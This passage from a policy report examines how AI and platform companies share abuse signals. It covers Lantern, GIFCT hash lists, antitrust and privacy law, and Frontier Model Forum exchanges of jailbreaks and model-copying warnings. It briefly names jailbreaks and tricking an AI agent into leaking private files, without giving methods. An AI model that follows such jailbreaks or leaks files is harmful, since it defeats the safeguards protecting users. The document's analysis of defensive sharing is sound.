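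The 8% is the ratio of new actions to signals shared, not the share of signals that worked. If a company shares 100 hashes, and only one matches anything, but that one matches a video that 500 people have posted, the other companies take 500 actions. The ratio is then 500 per 100, even though only one signal was useful. If a company shares 100 accurate account names, but the recipients have already closed every matching account, the ratio is zero, because Lantern counts only new actions. Similarly, when Meta shared signals about a Brazilian 17-year-old who appeared to be coercing girls, Roblox and Discord closed some accounts as a result, but other signals matched accounts they had already removed.

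The figures also undercount the actions. Reporting is voluntary, and the data come from 26 companies, some of which had only recently joined. A company may also receive a signal in one year and act on it in a later one.

The ratio of actions to signals has changed too much to serve as a measure of quality. From 2023 to 2025, companies reported 353,806 actions and about 2.05 million signals. Subtracting the 2025 figures leaves roughly 26 actions for every 100 signals in the first two years, compared with 8 in 2025. Yet the number of companies that met Lantern's standard for active participation nearly doubled in 2025. The ratio may have fallen because companies uploaded large batches of old links and hashes. The Tech Coalition has asked for more recent signals because others have often already dealt with older activity.

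None of these numbers measures how many actions were mistakes or how much abuse would have continued without Lantern. A better test would be to take a random sample of signals and record whether each one matched nothing, confirmed something the recipient already knew, led to a new action or turned out to be wrong. The Tech Coalition planned to move partway towards this in 2026 by collecting results throughout the year and recording matches to accounts that companies had already acted against.

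### Which AI companies take part

Google, Meta and Microsoft build generative models and take part in Lantern, but they also run large services where people post, send or store content. Adobe, which makes image generators, had enrolled in Lantern by the end of 2025 but wasn't yet contributing regularly. More AI companies belong to the Tech Coalition itself, but membership doesn't make a company part of Lantern. Stability AI and Nvidia joined the coalition in 2025, and a child-safety lead at OpenAI sits on its board.

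Companies shared 5,641 AI-related signals through Lantern in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All were web addresses, most often links to nudify services, and all came from social media companies. The Tech Coalition said that in 2026 it would try to recruit companies that offer AI products and start a group for them to work out what to share.

A model provider could compare those links with the websites and app-store pages of its own customers, and investigate any that appear on both lists. This might have exposed the fashion-preview app before the provider's filter flagged any requests, and without anyone reading a prompt. The provider would need to know where each customer's app is available, which is another reason to ask at sign-up.

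Providers would find it harder to share signals about end users. Another company can't tell whom a safety identifier refers to, so the provider would need the user's email address from the app operator. Operators could make their identifiers match across apps by hashing email addresses in the same way, but they would have to give up the secret keys that protect their users' privacy.

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, along with six other companies including TikTok, Roblox and GitHub. X, a founding member, left the same year. GIFCT's annual report doesn't list Anthropic among the companies that use the hash database or are connecting to it. Those companies mostly deal with content their users post, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for help with an attack usually types a new question. Anthropic may gain more from GIFCT's other work. After a serious attack, for example, members receive briefings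 on what happened, the ideology behind it and, when relevant, what to look for on their own services.

### Secret lists and mistaken entries

Outsiders can't inspect these lists, so they have to trust the people who run them. Some secrecy is justified, because someone with a copy of a list could alter a picture until it no longer matched, and researchers have recovered blurry images from some perceptual hashes. Possessing child abuse images is also a crime in most countries, so very few people can lawfully compare an entry with the original.

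An independent audit can address the problem without making a list public. NCMEC hired the business services company Concentrix to check its list in 2023, and reported that 99.99% of the files reviewed were child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that the list was accurate, but at that rate a list of 5 million files would still contain about 500 mistakes.

There is much less evidence about the accuracy of GIFCT's database. By the end of 2025, members had commented on only about 2% of its hashes. The great majority of comments agreed with the entry, but companies chose which hashes to comment on, so the other 98% may be less accurate. GIFCT could estimate the error rate by having outside experts check a random sample. If they found ten errors among 1,000 hashes, the database would probably contain around 24,000 errors. The experts couldn't check some entries, because companies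 delete the original files when their retention periods end.

A list can be biased even when its entries are accurate. GIFCT originally accepted only content connected with groups on a United Nations sanctions list that covers al-Qaeda and ISIS. An article from GNET, GIFCT's own research network, argued that this could bias the database even if the sanctions list was fair, because content from terrorists who weren't under sanctions would be left out. GIFCT has since added categories based on what the content does, such as glorifying an attack, and about 92% of hashes now carry one of these labels. The change addresses part of the criticism, but the labels don't show which movements are represented. GIFCT also commissioned a review of its entry criteria from START, an American terrorism research centre, and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out START's recommendations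 during 2025.

### When one company's mistake spreads

Sharing hashes and account signals can make one company's mistake far more damaging. Suppose a parent photographs a toddler's rash for a doctor, and a company's reviewer mistakes the picture for abuse. If the company shares the picture's hash and the parent's email address with other companies, the parent could also lose an email account, a games account and access to a payment app.

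Lantern and GIFCT both say that each company decides for itself how to act on shared information. This is an important safeguard when the recipient can view the image itself. It is weaker when a reviewer has 200 cases and knows that another company has already confirmed the abuse. An account signal is riskier still, because the recipient may find only an ordinary profile with the same email address. Under Lantern's rules, the recipient should then take no action.

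Correcting a mistake also takes more than deleting a signal. Only the company that uploaded a Lantern signal can delete it, and deleting it doesn't reopen the accounts that other companies have closed. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 with account information. Some deletions may have corrected mistakes, while others may have followed Lantern's retention schedule. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deleted signal, which is good for privacy but makes it impossible to tell how many were wrong. Each recipient should therefore record which signal led to which action, so that it can review the case if the signal is deleted.

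Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch and reviewed two parts of it in 2025 at the Tech Coalition's request. One review covered financial institutions, because losing a bank or payment account can prevent someone from paying rent. The other covered AI-generated abuse material, where BSR thought the offenders were more likely to be children themselves. Lantern introduced stricter rules in 2025 for such cases, for example when a 14-year-old makes a fake nude of a classmate. A company must take extra care to confirm that sharing is necessary, and the signal should go only to the company it directly concerns, not to all 31 companies.

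These reviews examined Lantern's rules and risks but, unlike the audit of NCMEC's list, did not test a sample of signals for accuracy. Thirty of the 31 participants completed Lantern's training and compliance review in 2025, and the other joined too late to take part. This is good evidence that companies know the rules, but weaker evidence that their signals are correct.

### Pressure to add more

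Shared systems tend to grow. GIFCT started with images and videos from groups on the sanctions list. It added attackers' own videos in 2019, the year a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. After a review in 2021, it added manifestos and branded propaganda. For 2026, it planned to discuss sharing web addresses and studying how users move between services. Lantern has added financial institutions and a label for people who force victims into sadistic acts.

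There is a good reason for each of these additions, and GIFCT publishes its criteria so that people can object. But once companies have connected their services to a shared list, a government could try to suppress any picture by getting its hash added. Members decide for themselves how to respond to a match, which offers some protection, but less if the law requires them to act on it.

The case for sharing also gets weaker as the categories get broader. Almost everyone agrees that companies should remove child abuse images, and these can usually be identified from the picture alone. People disagree much more about what glorifies terrorism, and a single message from a suspected fraudster may prove nothing. Companies should keep a separate list for each category, with its own published criteria and audit, so that a company can join the list for child abuse images without agreeing to block anything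 else.

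## Legal limits on what companies may share

The provider that removed the fashion-preview app may want to warn four rivals before the operator moves to one of them. Its draft message might include the app's name and web address, the founder's name and email address, and some of the users' prompts, along with a request that the rivals not supply the operator. The provider can share the app's name and web address with little risk, but the rest of the message would raise problems under several laws.

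### Warning rivals and agreeing whom to refuse

The request at the end is the riskiest part. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree not to deal with somebody form a group boycott, which can be illegal even if the target behaved badly. In Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild kept a list of these shops and ran its own tribunals. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, and that it would have been illegal even if the copying had also been against the law.

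Antitrust law treats exchanging facts differently from agreeing how to act on them. In Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States (1925), cement makers shared details of contracts to catch builders who used a guaranteed price to order more cement than a job needed. They also exchanged lists of customers who paid late. The Supreme Court allowed both practices, and it mattered that the companies had not agreed how to treat the customers on the lists.

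Courts now condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits and harms. Under Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985), automatic condemnation is more likely if the companies dominate a market or control something the target needs in order to compete. Only a few providers sell the most capable models, so a joint refusal by those providers to serve a customer would be especially risky. If they wrongly accused a security startup of hacking, it might have no other supplier.

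The provider should therefore delete the request and let each rival decide under its own rules, as Lantern's members do. The rivals shouldn't promise in advance to act on each other's warnings, or penalise a company that keeps the customer. If all four investigate and independently refuse the operator, they haven't formed a boycott, but an email saying "we have all agreed to drop them" would suggest that they had.

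The message should also leave out what the customer paid. In a lawsuit over pork prices, the Justice Department argued that sharing information can break the law even without proof of an agreement to fix prices, according to *Recent DOJ settlements statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk*. The department stressed how sensitive, detailed and recent the information was, and whether it was public. An abuse warning is usually detailed and recent, but it shouldn't include anything about prices that a rival could use.

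### The lawsuit over slowing AI down

A lawsuit over a different kind of cooperation has made these questions more urgent. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies made this agreement largely on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

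Even if the subscribers won, abuse warnings wouldn't become illegal. The subscribers object to a joint decision that affects every customer, whereas a warning gives each company facts it can use to make its own decision about one customer. But their argument would apply to a shared blacklist that members had to follow, because the blacklist would also replace separate decisions with a collective one.

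For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited National Society of Professional Engineers (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap work would endanger the public.

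Abuse warnings are easier to justify than a slowdown because they can protect companies from fraud and their customers from harm without reducing what honest customers can buy. The experts' arguments against a broad exemption therefore do not apply to sharing signals, but they are a good reason not to rely on the word "safety" to excuse a blacklist.

#### Guidance from regulators

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. The agencies asked for public comments in February 2026, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on an update. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbors, or protected categories, for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity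 in the new guidelines.

In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a policy statement that sharing cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The statement is about attacks on computers, but the same reasoning supports sharing the web address of a nudify app.

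An article in Lawfare argues that even a perceived threat of antitrust enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating. Felstead (2025) raises the same concern in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan, though private plaintiffs can still sue.

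A new antitrust exemption from Congress looks less likely. Senators tried to add a narrow one for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). These objections concern a coordinated slowdown, so a modest request for guidance on abuse signals might get a better reception.

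### Sending a customer's words

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store the public's messages can disclose. They may disclose a message's contents with the user's consent, or when necessary to protect their own rights or property. They may also send contents to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children with a report of child abuse material, and to a government body in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

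None of these exceptions clearly allows a provider to send users' prompts to a rival just because the rival might be the next target. The emergency exception covers only disclosures to governments, so a provider that expects a customer to attack a hospital tomorrow can use it to send the customer's prompts to the FBI but not to another AI company.

The Act is much less strict about records such as names, email addresses and IP addresses. A company generally needs an exception to give these to the government voluntarily, but it may give them to another company. The provider can therefore more easily tell a rival who the abusive customer is than what the customer wrote.

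Paraphrasing the prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the Act defines "contents" to include information about a message's meaning. The provider would do better to quote the app's advertisements, which are public.

It isn't clear how far the Act covers AI models. Congress wrote it with email and rented computing in mind, whereas a prompt goes to a machine that the provider runs. A provider free to read stored prompts for its own purposes may also fall outside part of the Act. But a successful plaintiff can receive at least $1,000, so wrongly sharing the prompts of 5,000 users could cost $5 million. A provider should therefore obtain clear consent in its terms for sharing content in confirmed cases, and require app operators to obtain the same consent from their users.

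### Naming a person in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data. It doesn't protect information about companies as such, so the provider can share the app's name. The founder's name and email address are personal data, even if they appear on a public website.

Few abusers would consent to a warning about themselves, so the provider would probably rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for sharing. It must then have a proper purpose, share only what that purpose requires, and show that the person's interests don't outweigh the provider's. The GDPR recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest. Warning two companies about a confirmed fraudster who is likely to approach them could pass this test, but sending every suspicious user's email address to 50 companies almost certainly wouldn't.

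Article 10 of the GDPR may be a bigger obstacle. It allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. Countries apply this differently. In the Netherlands, for example, a shared blacklist that contains criminal data may need a licence from the data protection authority. A provider should therefore get local legal advice before it labels a European user a criminal.

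Replacing a person's name with a code takes the data outside the GDPR only in some cases. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify the person. A random safety identifier might therefore fall outside the GDPR once a rival receives it, but it would be nearly useless to the rival. A hashed email address remains personal data because the recipient can match it to a customer, which is also why it is useful.

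#### The exemption for scanning messages

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of messages between people. Email and messaging services need an exemption from it to scan private messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. The exemption lapsed in April 2026. In July, the European Parliament voted for a narrower version, according to its *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). EU governments then approved reinstating it until April 8, 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

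The exemption matters mainly to the companies that receive a provider's signals. If a provider shares the hash of an abuse image, a messaging service may need the exemption to look for that image in private messages. A provider whose model only edits photos is less likely to need the exemption, because the model isn't carrying a message between two people. The exemption doesn't permit scanning for fake nudes of adults or false invoices.

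### When the police are involved

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a provider searches its own systems for its own reasons, prosecutors can usually use what it finds. But if the police direct the search, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent. The search may then have required a warrant, and the judge may exclude the evidence if there wasn't one.

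A related problem arises when investigators look at more than the company did. In US v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's software recognised one of four pictures attached to an email as known abuse material. AOL sent the email and pictures to NCMEC, where an analyst opened them all. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government body or at least acted as the government's agent, and that the analyst had searched more than AOL had. Prosecutors could still use the evidence because courts later found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

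In US v. Wilson (2021), Google's software matched the hashes of four email attachments to those of images that its staff had previously identified as child sexual abuse. Google reported the files without anyone there opening them, and a police investigator then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an illegal search and overturned the conviction. Some other federal appeals courts have accepted that a hash match can be enough for police to open a file without a warrant.

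If a provider's software matches a file to another company's hash, a trained employee should normally view the file before the provider reports it, and the provider should note this in the report. The provider can accept tips from the police, but it should decide what to search under its own policy and ask for a warrant or other legal order when the police want a particular user's content.

These rulings also complicate proposals to make scanning compulsory, an option the judge in the Apple case suggested lawmakers could consider. If American law forced companies to search, defendants would have a stronger argument that the companies were acting for the government.

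### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has removed many of these obstacles to sharing information about computer attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies share a "cyber threat indicator" for a cybersecurity purpose despite any other law, including the Stored Communications Act. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* also exempts this sharing from antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove information that it knows is personal and that isn't directly related to the threat.

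The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) gives companies that follow these rules immunity from lawsuits over the sharing. The Act doesn't require companies to share a warning or act on one. It also doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*. A provider can warn a rival about an attacker's methods, but the companies can't use the Act to justify jointly refusing to serve the attacker.

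#### Whether misuse of a model counts

An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as malicious reconnaissance, a security weakness or a way to defeat a security control. A threat must involve a possible unauthorised attempt to harm a computer system or the information on it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so violating a provider's usage policy is not by itself a threat.

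No court appears to have applied these definitions to the misuse of a generative model. The table gives the most natural reading.

| Misuse | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware to attack a hospital | Yes | It threatens the hospital's computers |
| Writing emails that trick staff into revealing passwords | Yes | The definition includes tricking authorised users into helping an attack |
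| Writing fake invoices | Usually not | The victim loses money, but nobody attacks a computer, unless the fraudster also breaks into an email account |
| Making a fake nude | No | It harms a person, not a computer system |
| Asking how to grow a dangerous virus | No | The danger is biological |
| Tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules | Sometimes | Making an AI agent leak private files is covered; making a chatbot write a forbidden story probably isn't |

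Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about cyberattacks. He sees a good argument that the Act's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he also favoured adding definitions for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy of it. Congress could extend the Act to dangerous biology requests at the same time, but it should write separate privacy rules for them, because a student's question is much more personal than a computer's address.

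#### Whether the Act is in force

The Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but only until December 11 unless Congress extends it again. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the relevant Senate committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

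If the Act lapsed, anything companies had shared while it was in force would stay protected. Some new sharing would still be legal, but companies would have to rely on the ordinary rules. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing during the year of uncertainty, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. A provider should design its programme to be lawful without the Act and treat the immunity as extra protection.

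### Fairness to the person named

A warning can also harm the person it names, who may be innocent. If the founder of the fashion-preview app had sold the business a month before the abuse began, the provider's warning could cause her to lose access to the model that her next company depends on.

#### Notice and correction

The provider should tell people that it has shared information about them and explain how to challenge it. It can delay telling them if that would endanger a victim or an investigation. Under the GDPR, a company that obtains personal data from somebody else must generally tell the person the data is about within a month. People can ask for a copy of the data and have errors corrected. The company that shared the data must pass corrections on to the recipients unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

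The GDPR also limits decisions made solely by software. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same rule might apply to a clearinghouse that labelled someone "92% likely to be an abuser" if providers routinely refused people with high scores.

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act might apply to a clearinghouse that kept files on individuals and helped companies decide whom to accept as customers. It already applies to ChexSystems, which many banks check before opening an account. If a company rejects someone because of such a report, that person has a right to learn where it came from and to dispute mistakes. The law protects consumers, not businesses, so it would help an individual subscriber more than an app operator.

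#### Evidence and expiry

Cifas, a British non-profit that runs a fraud database, offers a practical model. Before adding someone to the database, a company must have enough evidence to confidently report them to the police. That person can complain to the company and then to Cifas, and can often take the complaint to an independent ombudsman. Most records of fraud by the person named stay in the database for six years.

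Six years is too long for most AI abuse signals. An IP address may belong to someone else within days, so its listing should expire within weeks. An email address might reasonably stay on a list for a year, and longer only if a company confirms new abuse. The hash of a confirmed child abuse image can stay indefinitely because it identifies the image rather than a suspect.

#### Claims for wrongful exclusion

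A person or company on a list may sue for defamation if the listing was false and damaged their reputation. Many American states protect good-faith warnings between companies with a shared interest, but a company can lose this protection if it knew the warning was false or sent it to people who didn't need it. An app operator might also sue for interference with its business relationships.

These claims can be unpredictable. The marketing company e360 sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer, and won $11.7 million after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. A trial judge later reduced the award to $27,002, and in 2011 an appeals court reduced it to $3 because e360 had not properly proved its losses. A business that could show exactly which contracts it lost would have a stronger claim.

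Fair procedures can also help a company defend against antitrust claims. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange told its members to cut their direct telephone connections to two Texas securities firms and refused to tell the firms why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law by giving them no notice or chance to respond. Later cases have limited this ruling, and a fair hearing can't make every boycott legal. But a company that explains its evidence is less likely to make a mistake, and can more easily show that it wasn't just trying to hurt a competitor.

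### What companies can share

The table covers voluntary sharing between companies in the United States and the EU. "Freely" means the ordinary legal risk is low if the information is accurate.

| Signal | How easily companies can share it | Main conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public web address or name of an abusive app | Freely | Give the evidence; don't agree on a joint refusal |
| General description of a new method of abuse | Freely | Leave out prompts, prices and details that identify users |
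| Hash of a confirmed child abuse image | Freely, through an established list | Check the image first; messaging services in the EU need the exemption to scan for it |
| Technical details of a computer attack | Freely while the 2015 Act is in force; under conditions if it lapses | Remove unrelated personal data |
| Hash of an adult's intimate image | Under conditions | Get the victim's agreement where possible; let recipients check matches |
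| Name, email address, IP address or payment details of a confirmed abuser | Under conditions | Legal basis in the EU, few recipients, correction and an expiry date |
| Safety identifier | Under conditions | Of little use to a rival unless it can match the code to a person |
| Users' prompts and private outputs | Hardly at all | Usually needs consent or a specific legal exception |
| Unconfirmed suspicion or risk score about a named person | Hardly at all | High risk of error, defamation and unlawful automated decisions |
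| Child abuse image itself | Not with other companies | Send it to NCMEC or another authorised body |
| Customer lists, prices or a promise to refuse someone | Hardly at all | Antitrust law; the 2015 Act doesn't protect it |

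## Sharing misuse information between frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, already share some of the information that the law allows. They started years after social networks did, and most of the information they have described sharing is about weaknesses in models rather than abusive customers. Warnings about customers could help because someone can split a harmful project across several companies' models, leaving each company with only a partial view of it.

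### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and all six members take part in a voluntary information-sharing agreement that the Forum announced in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It covers three kinds of information:

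- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A member might share the name of a likely attacker or the technical traces of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a chemical weapon.

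These categories suit companies that want to protect their models from attackers, but they fit ordinary customer abuse badly. Neither the operator of the fashion-preview app nor the people behind the invoice fraud broke into a model or endangered national security, so the agreement gives their providers no clear basis for warning the other members.

The agreement also limits what members may do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and planning for incidents. Marketing isn't one of them, which should reassure members that disclose weaknesses in their own models to competitors.

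The Frontier Model Forum's account of the first year is positive but vague. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve honest or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum called the results "promising" and said they had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

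Neither account contains figures. The Forum hasn't said how many items members shared, how many members contributed, how quickly a warning reached the others, or how many of the jailbreaks worked on a recipient's model. It also hasn't described a case in which a warning stopped somebody. Outsiders can't tell whether the six companies exchange warnings every day or a few times a year. Lantern's published totals have serious weaknesses, but critics can at least examine them, and the Forum could publish similar totals without helping attackers.

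The Forum also doesn't include every frontier developer. xAI, which several victims have sued over Grok's images, isn't a member. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### Warnings about model copying

Some members have also started working together against companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for copying that usually breaks the teacher model's terms of use.

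In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. A developer therefore has to find links between accounts, and another developer may hold the evidence, such as a payment card used on both companies' systems.

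Evidence that someone is copying a model can be ambiguous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that every common copying method also has honest uses. For example, many researchers ask a strong model to grade a weaker model's answers and explain the grades, but a copier may ask for the same explanations to use as training data.

Copying can affect safety because a student may learn its teacher's skills without its safeguards. Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that when developers openly release such copies, people can misuse them without any safeguards. Meserole runs the Forum, whose members also lose money when competitors copy their models. This probably helps explain why they were willing to cooperate. Still, the exchange suggests that rivals can share information about suspicious users when they want to.

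On April 23, the White House promised to promote wider information sharing by American developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The government also planned to give companies information about foreign campaigns to copy AI models, according to Security Management. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the organisations responsible for these campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.

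### Threat reports

Several developers publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. One is OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, whose June 2025 edition appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Meserole cites reports from Google and Anthropic as evidence that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents in several stages of cyberattacks. Less skilled criminals have sold ransomware they wrote with AI.

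Anyone can read these reports, so they also help banks, small developers and the police. The Forum has used OpenAI's reports, along with jailbreaks that Anthropic published, to brief researchers at other member companies. But each developer chooses which cases to describe, so the reports can't show how common misuse is. Because abusers can read the reports too, developers have good reason to leave out the account details that another developer would need to recognise the same person.

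### Government centres and industry proposals

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects warnings from companies in one industry, such as banking, and shares them with the others. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as the first to focus on a technology instead of an industry. The AI-ISAC would probably help AI companies exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals and power companies.

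Nobody has set a date for opening the AI information-sharing center. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described only an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA (2025) had already published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI and cybersecurity. In November 2026, a White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes no new rule or legal protection. CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that this absence could hamper the task force's work with critical infrastructure operators.

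The government may not need a new centre (an AI-ISAC) to share information about AI-enabled cyberattacks. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, makes this argument, and Meserole told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster. Both represent existing channels, so their view isn't surprising, but some evidence supports it. In August 2026, without an AI-ISAC, three federal agencies warned water utilities and manufacturers that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a type of industrial controller.

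Companies made two further proposals that month. On August 4, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participants would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) says the draft calls for confidential reports, including of near misses, and for independent governance that no single vendor can control. However, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented it as a draft for public comment. SAFE also mainly addresses failures of AI systems, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a customer who deliberately uses a working model to commit fraud.

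On August 27, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask frontier developers to share tools and credible threat assessments with governments, security partners and the maintainers of open-source software. They don't mention sharing with other frontier developers, and they don't create a body to handle any of the sharing. The letter also has no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

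*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hope to launch a more permanent body by early 2027, modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. It would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things, but nobody has explained how it would enforce those standards.

### Whether the hash-list model carries over

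Lists of child abuse images work because the same images turn up repeatedly, they are plainly illegal, matching them takes little computing power, a trusted clearinghouse runs the lists, and the law allows companies to use the lists. The table applies these five conditions to four kinds of misuse.

| Condition | CSAM | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same item recurs | Known images do; newly generated ones don't | Bank details and web addresses do; wording often doesn't | Servers and malware often do, for a short time | Rarely |
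| Illegality is plain | Usually | Rarely from the text alone | Often not, because authorised testers do similar work | Rarely, because researchers ask similar questions |
| Matching is cheap | Yes, for copies | Yes, for account numbers and addresses | Yes, for technical traces; no, for behaviour | No |
| A trusted clearinghouse exists | Yes | For banks, but not for AI developers | Yes, several | Only the Forum's small channel |
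| The law protects sharing | Largely, through established lists | Only a little | Yes, while the 2015 Act is in force | Only a little |

#### Child sexual abuse material

Frontier developers can use and add to the existing hash lists of child sexual abuse material, so they don't need a new clearinghouse for it. Those lists miss new pictures, but developers can also share information that stays useful beyond a single picture, such as the web address of an abusive app or a description of how users got past an image filter. Lantern is a better place for these warnings than the Forum because its participants already handle child-safety cases.

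#### Fraud

A fraudster can ask a model to reword a letter a thousand times, so a list of known letters would be nearly useless. But the fraudster also needs a bank account to receive the money, and opening a new one takes more effort than rewriting a letter, so the same account number may appear in many fake invoices. If a bank has confirmed that an account is fraudulent, a provider can easily check whether users are putting its number into payment requests.

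A match still doesn't prove that the user is a fraudster. Somebody who receives a suspicious invoice may paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is genuine. Blocking that person would be a mistake, so the provider has to look at what the user is asking the model to do.

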